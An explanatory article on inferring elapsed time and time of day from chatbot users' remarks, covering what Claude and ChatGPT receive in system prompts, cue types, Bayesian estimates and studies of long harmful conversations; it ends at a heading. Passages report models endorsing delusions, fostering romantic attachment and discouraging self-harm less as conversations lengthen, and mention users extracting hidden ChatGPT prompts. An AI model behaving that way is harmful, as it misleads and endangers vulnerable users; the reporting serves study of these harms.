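# Inferring elapsed time and time of day from what chatbot users write

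## What does a chatbot know about the time, and why would it have to guess?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are apps built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text. Users often mention the time in passing, for example by writing that it is 3 a.m., that they can't sleep, or that they have been chatting all day. Inferring time from such remarks means working out, without a clock, what hour it is for the user or how long the user has been chatting. A model may have to do this during a conversation, and a researcher or a worried parent may do it afterwards from a saved transcript without timestamps.

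A temporal cue is anything in a user's text that gives evidence about how much time has passed or what time of day it is. A stated cue is one the user puts into words, such as an hour, a missed meal or a night without sleep. An indirect cue is a topic or way of writing that doesn't mention time but is more common at some hours than others.

A chatbot may have to guess the time, even though the computer it runs on has a clock and the company's servers record when messages come in. Very little of that information reaches the model, because of the way the app passes a conversation along.

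### What the model receives at each turn

A language model does nothing between messages. When the user presses send, the app puts together one long text and passes all of it to the model, which generates a reply and stops. On the next turn, the app does the same with a text that is one exchange longer. *Why Time Matters For AI*, by the AI Heart Project, describes the usual form of this text as a list of entries, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and the words themselves. The first entry is the system prompt, text that the operator places before the conversation. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow in order.

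Commercial products add more to the model's input. *How ChatGPT stores memories about you*, a blog summary of reverse engineering by Manthan Gupta, lists what ChatGPT's model receives, in order: two layers of instructions, some data about the session, stored facts about the user, a digest of recent chats, the messages of the current chat and the newest message.

The model still receives the messages in order, but usually without their times. The standard list has no field for a timestamp, which is a machine-recorded date and time attached to a message, though developers can add one. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with a string such as 2025-12-04T10:22:44Z at the front of every message. They call the default condition, in which a model cannot take account of the real time that passes between messages, "temporal blindness".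 The final Z in the timestamp marks Coordinated Universal Time, so a chatbot would still need the user's time zone to know whether 10:22 was mid-morning or the middle of the night.

### Three different unknowns

Time of day and elapsed time are separate questions, and elapsed time can mean either the length of a sitting or the gap between messages. Time of day is the user's local clock time when they send a message. A sitting is one stretch of chatting without a long break, and it may run across several conversations or take up only part of one. Gaps between messages can last seconds or weeks.

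Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a resignation letter, and the chatbot drafts one. The user writes "shorter please" and gets a shorter draft. The user then asks how much notice to give, and the chatbot answers. Here are four ways that conversation could have happened, with every word the same.

| Circumstances | When the user's three messages went out | Time of day at the last message | Current sitting so far | Longest gap between these messages |
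|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quick errand after lunch | 13:00, 13:02, 13:05 | Early afternoon | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| The same errand at night | 03:00, 03:02, 03:05 | Night | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| After a morning in other chats, since 07:00 | 13:00, 13:02, 13:05 | Early afternoon | 6 hours 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Back after a few days away | 13:00 and 13:02 on Monday, 13:05 on Thursday | Early afternoon | Just begun | 3 days |

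A model that receives only the messages cannot tell these rows apart, and knowing the value in one column does not determine the others. The user in the second row has been chatting for only five minutes in that sitting, though the late hour might look like a cause for concern. The user in the third row has been chatting for over six hours in broad daylight, and nothing in the current conversation shows this. In the last row, the sitting has only just started, although three days of elapsed time (the real time between two points in a conversation, gaps included) separate the first message from the last.

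Prolonged use means a sitting of many hours, or repeated long sittings that displace sleep, meals or other activities. Only the third row comes close to this. Counting messages would not identify that row, because all four rows have the same number of messages.

### A model asked to date its own conversation

In a small demonstration in January 2026, the AI Heart Project reopened an old conversation and asked a model to estimate when each message had been sent. The user had written three messages on 7 January, between 19:54 and 19:59, and three more on 16 January, between 17:14 and 17:16. The model dated the first message correctly, but it wrongly placed the other two messages from 7 January on 16 January, at 17:00 and 17:05. It put the last three at 17:10, 17:11 and 17:16, each within four minutes of the actual time.

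The pattern is consistent with the information the model probably had. According to *Why Time Matters For AI*, chatbots often receive the time of the first message along with its text, and the system prompt commonly contains the current date and time. The model would then know when the conversation started and what the time was now, but would have to guess the times in between. It gave the later messages plausible times a few minutes apart, all on the present day. As a result, it put the nine-day break after the first message instead of the third and made a two-minute sitting last sixteen minutes.

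This is an illustration rather than a study, because it covers one conversation with one unnamed model, and a second attempt might have come out differently. It also tests a slightly different question from the main one, because the model had to date messages that said little or nothing about time. It doesn't show whether a model does better when a user writes "it's past midnight here".

A chatbot can also give such a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence* describes a related failure, in which a user asks ChatGPT to run a timer. ChatGPT can describe a timer or write code for one, but it cannot reliably act as one, and it tends to give an answer that sounds right instead.

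### What Anthropic and OpenAI supply

How much a model has to guess depends on what the operator puts into the prompt. The evidence here concerns Claude and ChatGPT; Gemini, Grok and Copilot may work differently.

Anthropic's documentation page *System Prompts* says that Claude's web and mobile apps use the system prompt to provide up-to-date information, "such as the current date", at the start of every conversation. The prompt contains a placeholder, which Anthropic's software replaces with the date before the model receives the text. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the prompt of 9 November 2026 for that model, and its only reference to the present moment is a placeholder named currentDateTime. The placeholder appears in a paragraph about the limits of the model's knowledge, which tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking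 to someone from the current date. The prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) have the same placeholder in the same place.

The placeholder's name suggests a date and an hour, but it is unclear whether the hour is included. An unofficial leak, *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, includes a line giving the current date as Friday, April 17, 2026, with no hour or time zone. That line does not appear in the published prompt, so it doesn't show what fills the placeholder. If Claude gets only a date, it cannot distinguish the cases in the first two rows of the table above.

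Claude can also receive a hint about a conversation's length. The Opus 5 prompt mentions a "long_conversation_reminder", which Anthropic attaches to a user's message to help the model keep following its instructions over a long conversation. The prompt does not define "long" or connect the reminder to elapsed time, so a thousand messages might trigger it whether they were sent in quick succession or over a season.

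The published prompts do not cover every use of Claude. A differently worded version of Anthropic's *System prompts* states that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and uses unpublished versions in other chats. Those versions could contain more or less information about the time. The published prompts also do not apply to the Claude API, which outside developers use to build their own products on Claude. A developer who wants the model to have the date there has to supply it.

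The most detailed evidence for ChatGPT comes from users who got the model to print its hidden instructions. The security blog Embrace The Red did this with OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025. Its *How ChatGPT Remembers You* reproduces a block of data about the user's account and device, including the entry "User's local hour is currently 17." Another entry gives the time since the user arrived on the page as 3,457 seconds, or a little under an hour. The prompt also included the current date and a list of about 40 recent conversations with their start times, given to the hour for most and more exactly for the newest five.

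A second output, which the programmer Simon Willison posted on 21 May 2025 under his user name, simonw (2025), has the same entry but gives the local hour as 6. The page's creation time is 14:11. If that is Coordinated Universal Time, it was 7:11 a.m. in California, where the output places him, so 6 is about right for a chat shortly beforehand.

Text obtained this way needs some caution, because a model can make up instructions it never received. Embrace The Red warns of this and points to an invented item in the output it obtained, a mention of "memory-wipe events" that never took place. Still, the local-hour line looks real. Two people got it in identical wording with different values, and it appeared among details that a model could hardly have guessed, such as browser versions and the age of the account. Willison relays an earlier, more detailed output from November 2024, in which ChatGPT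 gave the time to the second and the time zone as Europe/Paris.

So some ChatGPT users' models did receive the local hour in 2025, but others may not have, and the practice may have changed since. The hour appeared alongside the material for the "chat history" feature, which was limited to paid accounts at the time, according to an OpenAI help page quoted in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025). In *Give ChatGPT access to the current local time*, a request on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complains of often having to tell ChatGPT the time, though the phone already has it. One complaint is weak evidence of how the product works, but it is consistent with access to the time varying by account, app and month.

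Even when a chatbot is given the hour, that tells it only the time of day, not how much time has passed. The number of seconds on the page is a closer but still poor measure of how long a sitting has lasted. A browser tab left open since breakfast would make a short chat look long, and reloading the page halfway through would presumably make a long chat look short. Willison's output, from the iPhone app, didn't include this number. Neither output gave a time for each message in the current chat, so neither showed the gaps between messages.

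### Why anyone wants to know

A chatbot that doesn't know the time can't say whether a user should leave for the airport yet. *Why Time Matters For AI* describes another problem, in which a chatbot that misses a gap between messages may add yesterday's meals to today's calorie count. Interest in long sessions and late-night use comes mostly from concern about harm. Lost sleep appears in accounts of harmful chatbot use, including interviews with the people affected. A company that reminds users to take a break, as some laws now require, also needs some measure of how long they have been using the chatbot.

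The AI Heart Project argues in general terms that long stretches without rest and frequent messages go along with conditions such as panic, mania and sleep deprivation, and that a system able to recognise them could slow the exchange down or suggest a pause. This is plausible, but the project cites a study of rumination in depression and offers no data on chatbot users.

There is better evidence for a related claim, that models behave worse deep into a conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. The researchers cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and replayed 589 of these windows to a range of models, including gpt-4o, the OpenAI model behind most of the original chats, and older and newer models. Each model received the real conversation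 up to one of the user's messages and generated the next reply. A second model then scored that reply for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic affinity for the user and discouraging self-harm.

In a separate analysis, the researchers put older messages from the same conversation before the window. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 had shown delusional behaviour at a rate of 15.6% in the main test, which used short windows. Every 100 extra messages were associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in that behaviour, a rise of about 6 points in romantic and other relationship-building behaviour, and a fall of about 4 points in discouragement of harm. The researchers found no clear change in sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) or in outright help with harming someone. The effect of length persisted after they accounted for the possibility that the model was merely copying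 bad replies already in the longer text.

The abstract reports a more striking rise, from 30.0% to 41.1%, in failures to discourage self-harm with 350 extra messages. The results section charts discouragement of violence instead, so the estimates per 100 messages are safer to rely on, though they also have limits. The researchers picked these windows because they contained harmful behaviour, and 18 people who came to harm do not represent users in general. Moore and colleagues add that their replays leave out parts of real products, such as system prompts and memory of earlier conversations, so the test may underestimate how common these behaviours are in some real chatbots.

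*DelusionEval* measures the extra context by number of messages, and its analysis does not take into account when anyone sent them or how long they took. The model receives exactly the same text whether a user writes 100 messages in a single night or over a month. The analysis therefore gives a reason to worry about long conversations, but no evidence that late hours or long sittings do harm in themselves, and it does not test whether a model can detect either one.

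## Which remarks reveal the time or long use, and what does each one prove?

When an app supplies no clock, the model has to rely on the user's words. Stated cues fall into six kinds, and most kinds are evidence about only one of three things: the time of day, the length of the sitting or the gap between messages. The table gives an invented message for each kind and an ordinary situation in which the obvious reading would be wrong.

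| Kind of remark | Example message | What it bears on | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | "it's 3 a.m. and this still won't compile" | Time of day | The user works nights and got up at 4 p.m. |
| Greeting or part of the day | "what should I wear tonight?" | Time of day, loosely | The user is planning the evening at breakfast |
| Daily activity | "making dinner, can I swap cream for milk?" | Time of day, loosely | The user is cooking at noon for guests |
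| Bodily state | "can't sleep", "haven't eaten today" | Time of day (sleep); prolonged use, weakly | Jet lag; a fast before a blood test |
| Duration | "we've been talking all day" | Length of the sitting | Ten short visits between meetings |
| Return after a gap | "ok, back from work" | Gap between messages | The user kept chatting at work in another conversation, so the sitting never stopped |

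### What each kind of remark can show

A clock time is the most direct evidence of the hour, but it takes two to show how much time has passed. If a user writes "it's 9 p.m., quick question" and later "wow, 1 a.m. already", four hours have passed, assuming both remarks belong to the same night. The user may not have been chatting that whole time, since they could have watched a film in between.

Clock times can also be ambiguous. Vered Shwartz, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, says in the interview *Good night at 4 pm?!* (UBC Language Sciences, 2022) that 7:00 on a 12-hour clock may be morning or evening, and that people leave out the "a.m." when they expect the listener to work it out.

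Swahili speakers count the hours from sunrise and sunset, taken as 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (Hlavnova and Ruder, 2023) gives the example of 11.30 a.m., which is 5.30 in the morning in Swahili time. By the same count, 3 a.m. is nine at night, so a chatbot that read the phrase literally would be six hours off. A newsletter post about this work, *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, reports that 2023 language models did much worse on reasoning tasks in languages with different time expressions, such as Swahili. There is also far less Swahili than English text to train on, which may explain part of the gap.

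Mentions of daily activities are evidence of the hour only to the extent that people do those activities at regular times. *The sleep loss insult of Spring Daylight Savings in the US* (2020) reports that on an average Monday, mentions of breakfast in tweets peaked at 10:15 a.m., lunch at 1 p.m. and dinner at 8 p.m., roughly when people eat those meals. But a peak doesn't show how many mentions come at other hours, and someone who asks a chatbot about dinner may be writing a shopping list. "Making dinner" is better evidence than the word "dinner" alone, because it describes the activity as happening now.

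Remarks about bodily states are the easiest to read too much into. "Can't sleep" suggests that the user is in bed and that it is night, but it is little evidence of how long they have been chatting, since they may have only just started.

Research on Twitter gives some support for a link between remarks about sleeplessness and the hour. *Characterizing Sleep Issues Using Twitter* (McIver, Hawkins and colleagues, 2015) compared 896 people who had tweeted about sleep problems with 934 who had not. The study found the first group by searching for phrases such as "can't sleep" and "insomnia" and for the names of sleep medicines. These people tweeted less overall than the others but were more active during usual sleeping hours.

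This result concerns people's habits over at least ten days, not the hour at which they complained. The study also could not measure that hour reliably, because McIver approved the tweets by hand, starting with the newest whenever he logged on. The hours of the selected tweets therefore partly reflect his own working day.

Being online at night doesn't prove that someone has insomnia. In *Sleepless in America*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that people typically send about 18–20% of a day's US tweets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. They use unusually high night-time activity as a sign of sleeplessness across a whole state, but warn that it doesn't measure insomnia or poor sleep in an individual. *Perceived Impact of Social Media Use on Mental Health and Sleep-Related Outcomes*, a survey of social media users, suggests that sleeping badly may lead people to go online more at night, and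 that going online at night may also worsen their sleep. A chatbot user who can't sleep may therefore have started chatting because they were already awake.

A missed meal is even weaker evidence of prolonged use. A user who writes "I haven't eaten today" may be fasting or ill, or may have worked a shift without a break. The missed meal becomes good evidence if the user connects it to the chatting, as in "I got so caught up in this that I forgot to eat."

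Only statements of duration directly describe the length of a sitting, and what they prove depends heavily on their wording. "We've been talking for five hours straight" describes one long sitting. "We've been talking all day" may describe the same thing, or ten visits of a few minutes each. "We've been working on this novel for months" doesn't show how long the current sitting has lasted.

"Back from work" shows that a gap has just ended and roughly how long it was. It is also evidence against a long sitting, so it can help correct other remarks. If a user writes "back from work" and then "we've been talking all day" an hour later, the day probably included at least two sittings with a shift between them.

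### What people mean by "morning" and "night"

People disagree about which hours words like "afternoon" and "evening" cover. Shwartz (2022), in *Good Night at 4 pm?!*, asked online workers when morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night begin and end. She got 100 responses each from the United States and India, 91 from Brazil and 58 from Italy. Respondents in the four countries largely agreed about "morning" and treated "noon" as a short period around 12 p.m. They differed more about "afternoon" and "evening".

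On average, respondents said that night starts at 6:59 p.m. in the United States, 6:22 p.m. in Italy, 4:49 p.m. in India and 3:16 p.m. in Brazil. The Brazilian figure is less surprising given that Portuguese uses one word, *noite*, for both evening and night, and that the Brazilians' answers for afternoon, evening and night overlapped heavily. Even excluding Brazil, "it's night here" fits 7 p.m. as well as 3 a.m., so it is poor evidence that a user is up late.

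Respondents in several countries said that the survey lacked an expression for the time between midnight and sunrise. They suggested "late night", "early morning", "dawn" and "midnight". A user writing at 2 a.m. might therefore call it either night or morning.

The meanings may also change with the seasons. Shwartz ran the survey once, in October, and some respondents said their answers would depend on sunrise and sunset. The average start of night was within half an hour of sunset in Washington and Rome, and about an hour before it in New Delhi. In the interview with UBC Language Sciences, she says "good night" at 6 p.m. would surprise her in summer, but at 4:30 in December it would seem normal.

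Her survey is small, and it measures what people say the words mean, which may differ from how they use them. It also treats each country as having one language, though only 16% of the Indian respondents were native Hindi speakers and 35% were native Tamil speakers.

Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2018) studied when people actually use greetings in *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter*. They collected greetings from Twitter in late 2016 and kept about 10.5 million for which they could establish the country and local time. "Good morning" averaged 8:33 in the United States, and its Spanish equivalent averaged 9:43 in Spain. In many countries, people posted morning greetings later at weekends. French "bonjour" averaged 12:37 in France, because people use it all day to mean "hello".

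"Good night" varied far more, even within one language. In English-language tweets, its average time was 17:19 in Nigeria, 19:49 in the United Kingdom, 21:06 in the United States and 01:23 in Pakistan. Times also vary within each country, so these averages can't establish the hour of a particular message. The people in this study were greeting others in public, whereas a chatbot user who writes "good night" may just be closing the app.

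A chatbot used worldwide would need such information for many languages, and Shwartz tried to extract it automatically. Her most successful method overall searched Wikipedia for words such as "evening" near clock times and estimated when each part of the day begins and ends. For the four languages with survey data to compare against, it assigned between 65% and 90% of the minutes in a day to an acceptable expression. When she applied it to 27 languages, some results were plainly wrong. For example, it gave Finnish a 20-hour night because 81.9% of the Finnish matches were for "night".

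More recently, *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether language models adjust to the user's country. Models were given a conversation containing hints about where the user lived, such as the name of a French shop, followed by an image and the question "What time is it?" They had to choose between morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night. Switching the hints to another country changed more answers when there were more hints, so the models did adjust to some extent.

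The adjustment was small. For the three models that the researchers analysed country by country, adding hints or a statement of the user's country to a neutral conversation changed an average of 2.6% to 8.6% of answers, counting both time words and quantity words such as "few" and "most". The models' defaults were not culturally neutral. Qwen, a Chinese model, seemed closest to China, though the estimates for single countries are rough. The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so a changed answer wasn't necessarily a better one. The models were also choosing a word for an image, which is the reverse of working out the hour from a user's word.

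### Before a remark counts as evidence

A phrase such as "3 a.m." or "no sleep" in a message is not always evidence about the user's present situation. A model or researcher reading it has to work out whose time it refers to, when it applies, whether the user means it literally, and whether it is still true.

A remark about time or sleep may not describe the writer's own situation. When McIver and colleagues selected tweets, they accepted one whose writer had just taken Ambien, a sleeping pill, and hoped to sleep that night. They rejected one about a friend's prescription and another that merely stated that Ambien makes people sleepy. Chatbot conversations need slightly more care because users also paste in other people's words. "Good morning" at the top of a message may belong to an email the user wants to answer, and "it's 3 a.m. in Tokyo" may explain why a colleague isn't replying.

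**Does the remark describe now?** "I'm still up at 3 a.m." describes the present, "I was up at 3 a.m." the past, and "I'm always up at 3 a.m." a habit. A habit makes it somewhat more likely that any given message was sent at that hour, but the user may well be writing about it at midday. "Tonight" often refers to plans for an evening that hasn't started yet.

Remarks about time can be exaggerated or fictional. A user who says they've been waiting "forever" for a parcel hasn't told you how long they've waited, and a character in a story who mentions that it's late doesn't show that it's late for the writer.

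In language research, a statement's temporal validity is the period for which it holds. *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (Wenzel and Jatowt, 2024) defines it with a function, TV(s, t), which is true if the information in statement s is valid at time t and false otherwise. The paper's example is "I am driving home from work", which is probably no longer true five hours later. A second statement can change the estimate. If the driver adds that there is a massive traffic jam, the first statement is likely to hold for longer.

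Wenzel and Jatowt built a dataset from 1,685 tweets and asked crowdworkers how long each would stay valid, on a scale with steps such as "45 minutes–2 hours" and "2–6 hours". The tweets tended to stay valid for a few hours, partly because the researchers discarded any that the workers thought would last less than a minute or more than a month. In a sample they examined more closely, a third of the tweets contained at least two pieces of information with different lifespans. A chatbot message can too, such as "can't sleep, interview at 9", where the sleeplessness may end within the hour but the interview stays in the future until 9.

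A single cut-off is often too crude for this kind of remark, since nobody knows exactly when "making dinner" stops being true. *Chronocept* (2025) replaces the true-or-false function with a probability distribution over time, so a statement can gradually become less likely to hold, or be most relevant some time after the user writes it.

"It's 3 a.m." is accurate for one minute. After that, the reader has to add the elapsed time to get the current time, but doesn't know how much time has passed. Twenty messages later, it could be 3:25 a.m. or the following afternoon.

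A model may keep relying on an old remark even when it has a clock. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in Chinese in which a user had booked something like a health check or a visa interview. The stored notes included preparation instructions and the user's plan to rest "tonight" and keep preparing the next day. The user then returned to the same conversation, in some tests 30 or 120 days after the appointment, and asked for help planning. The researchers collected 940 responses from five models across several versions of the test, some set before the appointment.

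Models with a clock tool reliably looked up the current date. Some even noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but many responses still advised the user to prepare for it. Giving the model the current date directly reduced the error, and the error disappeared when the researchers also stated that the appointment date had passed. The experiment tested whether models use an old remark correctly, not whether they can infer the time from one. But it shows that a model can have both the date of a plan and today's date without drawing the obvious conclusion.

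### From a remark to a probability

Suppose a remark passes all of these checks. How much should it change someone's estimate that the user has been chatting for hours? That depends on two things. One is the base rate, which is how common long sittings are before anyone looks at the words. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the remark appears in long sittings than in the rest. Bayes' rule combines them:

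odds after the remark = odds before the remark × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a / (a + b).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2% of sittings last more than four hours, which gives starting odds of 1 to 49. The table compares two remarks across 10,000 sittings, of which 200 are long.

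| | "Talking all day" | "Can't sleep" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of long sittings with the remark | 5% | 3% |
| Share of other sittings with the remark | 0.1% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 50 | 3 |
| Long sittings with the remark | 10 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| Other sittings with the remark | About 10 of 9,800 | 98 of 9,800 |
| Odds after the remark | 50 to 49 | 3 to 49 |
| Probability that the sitting is long | About 51% | About 6% |

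"Talking all day" is strong evidence because it raises the probability of a long sitting from 2% to about 51%. Even so, almost half of the users who write it are not in a long sitting, because short sittings are so much more common. "Can't sleep" triples the odds but still leaves the probability at about 6%. Whether either figure is enough to act on depends on the consequences of being wrong.

Another weakness of the stronger remark is that it is absent from 95% of long sittings, so a chatbot that waited for it would catch 10 of the 200 and miss the other 190. If a user hasn't written "talking all day", the probability of a long sitting falls only from 2% to about 1.9%.

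The result is also sensitive to the smallest number in the table, the 0.1%. If people who drop in for ten short visits said "all day" more often, the remark might appear in 0.5% of the other sittings. The likelihood ratio would then be 10 instead of 50, and the probability would be about 17%. Estimating the 0.1% figure accurately would take many conversations with reliable timestamps, because the remark is so rare in ordinary sittings.

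"Can't sleep" is much better evidence that the user wrote between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. than that they had been chatting for over four hours, which remains unlikely even after the remark. If chatbot messages followed the pattern that Gong and colleagues report for tweets, about 20% of them would come in those night-time hours, giving starting odds of 1 to 4. If the phrase were ten times as common in night-time messages as in daytime ones (again an invented figure), the odds would become 10 to 4, or a probability of about 71%.

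### Two remarks with one cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two remarks can overstate the evidence when the remarks are related. Suppose that "no sleep" and "exhausted" each have a ratio of 3 for a sitting of more than four hours. Multiplying them gives 9, which raises the odds from 1:49 to 9:49, a probability of about 16%.

That calculation is right only if the remarks are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely, both among long sittings and among the rest. These two aren't independent, because a single bad night can produce both. A user who hasn't slept is likely to be exhausted whether they have been chatting for five hours or five minutes.

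The correct calculation uses a different ratio for the second remark:

ratio for both remarks = ratio for "no sleep" × ratio for "exhausted" among users who have already written "no sleep"

If half of the users who write "no sleep" also write "exhausted", in long and short sittings alike, the second ratio is 1, so the combined ratio stays at 3 and the probability at about 6%. If "exhausted" were slightly more common in long sittings, say 60% against 50%, the second ratio would be 1.2 and the probability would rise to about 7%. Both probabilities are less than half of the 16% that came from treating the remarks as separate evidence.

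"Exhausted" together with "we've been talking since lunch" would be a better pair, because a bad night could explain the tiredness but not the hours of chatting. A program that adds a point for every worrying phrase would score both pairs the same. It would also give five points to a user who writes "so tired" five times, even though one bad night may be the reason for all five.

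## How often do users reveal the hour or how long they have been chatting?

No one appears to have published a count of how often chatbot users mention the hour, a sleepless night or a missed meal, or say how long they have been chatting. AI companies hold huge numbers of timestamped conversations and may have counted such remarks privately. Published studies of real conversations have counted other things, such as personal disclosures, signs of loneliness and delusional beliefs. The percentages for "talking all day" in the earlier worked example are therefore guesses.

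### What researchers have counted instead

The most suitable data come from *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), a study of 187,093 conversations donated by 766 ChatGPT users in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each donor filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about recent symptoms of depression. Donors below the threshold for moderate symptoms had 9.7% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. local time, compared with 14.2% for donors at or above it.

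Averaged over all 766 people, that comes to about 11%. This is a better base rate for night-time chatting than the Twitter figure used earlier, though it covers fewer hours of the night and only people who take paid online surveys and use ChatGPT at least weekly.

Sehgal and colleagues could not tell why people were chatting at night, but they suggest insomnia, anxious rumination, caring for someone and shift work among the possible reasons. The users' own remarks might have settled this in some cases, but none of the labels the paper describes records a mention of the hour or of lost sleep. The labelling model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, also received only part of each long conversation, because the researchers cut the user's text to 1,500 characters for topics and 2,400 for labels such as loneliness. This would probably have removed a remark like "it's 4 a.m., I should stop", because people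 tend to write it at the end.

Other research has looked for personal or emotional remarks in general. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined personal disclosures in real conversations with language models, but a total count of disclosures doesn't show how many are about sleep or the time. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automatic classifiers to detect emotional signals, such as pet names, in heavy users' conversations. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

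If remarks about time are unevenly spread across users, an average rate could be misleading. A rate of 1% of conversations could mean that every user mentions the hour once in a hundred conversations, or that one user in fifty mentions it in half of theirs. Such remarks would give a chatbot a little information about every user in the first case, but none about 98% of users in the second.

Simulated conversations can't show how often real users reveal the hour or how long they have been chatting, though they are easier to obtain than real ones. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had one model play a user and another play a chatbot in 240 conversations. A separate model could then infer 33–41% of each invented user's profile, even though the prompt had told the "user" to treat personal information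 as private. Real users may likewise reveal more than they mean to. But when a simulated user writes "can't sleep", the phrase doesn't reflect a real time of day, and how often it appears depends on the model and the prompt.

*Before You Continue* (2026), a test of whether chatbots take elapsed time into account when safety depends on it, has the same limit. It can't show how often users give verbal time cues, because its own cues were written for the test. Its cues are also probably clearer than users' cues, because a panel of models had to agree on how much time each one implied.

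### Logs from 19 people who reported harm

Remarks about long nights might be most common among people whose chatbot use has gone badly wrong. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 such people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a separate paper from *DelusionEval*. Some answered a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The team left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the sample doesn't represent ordinary users, or even everyone who feels harmed.

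The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages and the longest has 5,067. One person's conversations contain 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, including the chatbot's replies. They span 583 days, an average of about 208 messages a day.

The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, and narrowed them to 28. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message. The codes cover sycophancy, romantic and friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. No code in the main text or in the appendix's full codebook covers sleep, meals or hours of use. The closest is probably the code for users who express isolation, which the model applied to 3,534 messages.

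The team chose codes partly for how common they were and partly for how worrying they were, so there may be no code for sleep because these users rarely mentioned it, or because their remarks about it seemed less alarming than delusions.

The codebook contains a few references to time. In one message, included as an example of text without mystical themes, a user asks "can i leave this thread and come back later", wanting to know if the work will still be there. This suggests that a gap may follow. The codebook also includes the sentence "I ate breakfast after I woke up", but only to illustrate an ordinary use of "woke" that the model should ignore. A keyword search for meals would still match that sentence.

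Moore and colleagues examine long conversations but, as in *DelusionEval*, they measure length in messages, not hours. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

Someone with access to the full logs could learn much more by adding a label for remarks about sleep and time, then comparing each remark with its timestamp. The paper gives the number of days between the first and last timestamped messages for 11 of the 19 people, and those 11 logs contain about 94% of all the messages. Outsiders can't easily make this comparison because the team is keeping the full logs private to protect the participants, but it has published its labelling tool.

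### What people report afterwards

The evidence that people lose sleep is stronger than the evidence that they tell the chatbot about it. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. They described disruptions including sleep deprivation, financial loss and strained relationships. But the interviews took place afterward, and the participants may never have mentioned their lost sleep to the chatbot at the time.

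Many people in the Moore study also gave interviews for this project, so researchers could read what those who remember sleepless nights wrote on those nights. Even a few such comparisons would be the first direct evidence of how often users don't mention lost sleep.

Individual stories have the same gap. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described addictive chatbot use, but these people were writing to other Reddit users rather than to a chatbot. Allan Brooks, whose spiral with ChatGPT drew wide press coverage, helped Moore and colleagues find participants, but their paper quotes nothing about his sleep or meals.

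Research on social media gives some idea of how many people a search for remarks would miss. But the Twitter study by McIver and colleagues can't measure this undercount, because anyone who slept badly and never tweeted about it could only have ended up in the comparison group.

*Measuring Adolescents' Well-being* (2020) checked the times of students' posts on VK, a Russian social network, against their answers to a survey about sleep. Students who posted after 1 a.m. slept about 30 minutes less than the others. But the correlation between late posting and a late bedtime was weak, at 0.25, and 36% of the students who did not post late still went to bed after 1 a.m. on average. Searching the text of posts for complaints about sleep, which the study did not do, would probably miss even more of these students, since most late posts presumably don't mention sleep, though it might catch a few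 who complained the next day.

*#Sleep_as_Android* (2016) collected 40,974 tweets carrying the hashtag of an app that records sleep. Nearly all were valid sleep logs, from 936 users, and the average night was about six hours. The logs don't depend on users' memory, but everyone in the sample chose to publish their sleep, and people who do that may sleep differently from people who don't.

### Why silence proves little

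A user who hasn't mentioned the time is less likely to have been chatting for hours, but how much less depends on how many long sittings include such a remark. In the earlier worked example, the probability barely changed because 95% of long sittings lacked the remark too. Even if half of all long sittings contained it, its absence would lower the probability of a long sitting only from 2% to about 1%. For the probability to fall to 0.2%, the remark would have to appear in about 90% of long sittings.

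There are good reasons to doubt that users readily mention the time or how long they have been chatting. An absorbed user may not notice the time. Another may know how late it is but not say so because they are embarrassed or don't want to be told to go to bed. Someone who has spent six hours fixing a spreadsheet may have no reason to write about anything else.

These explanations are plausible but untested. If the first is common, users could mention time less often in the longest sittings, and not mentioning it would then be slight evidence of long use.

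### A study that would settle it

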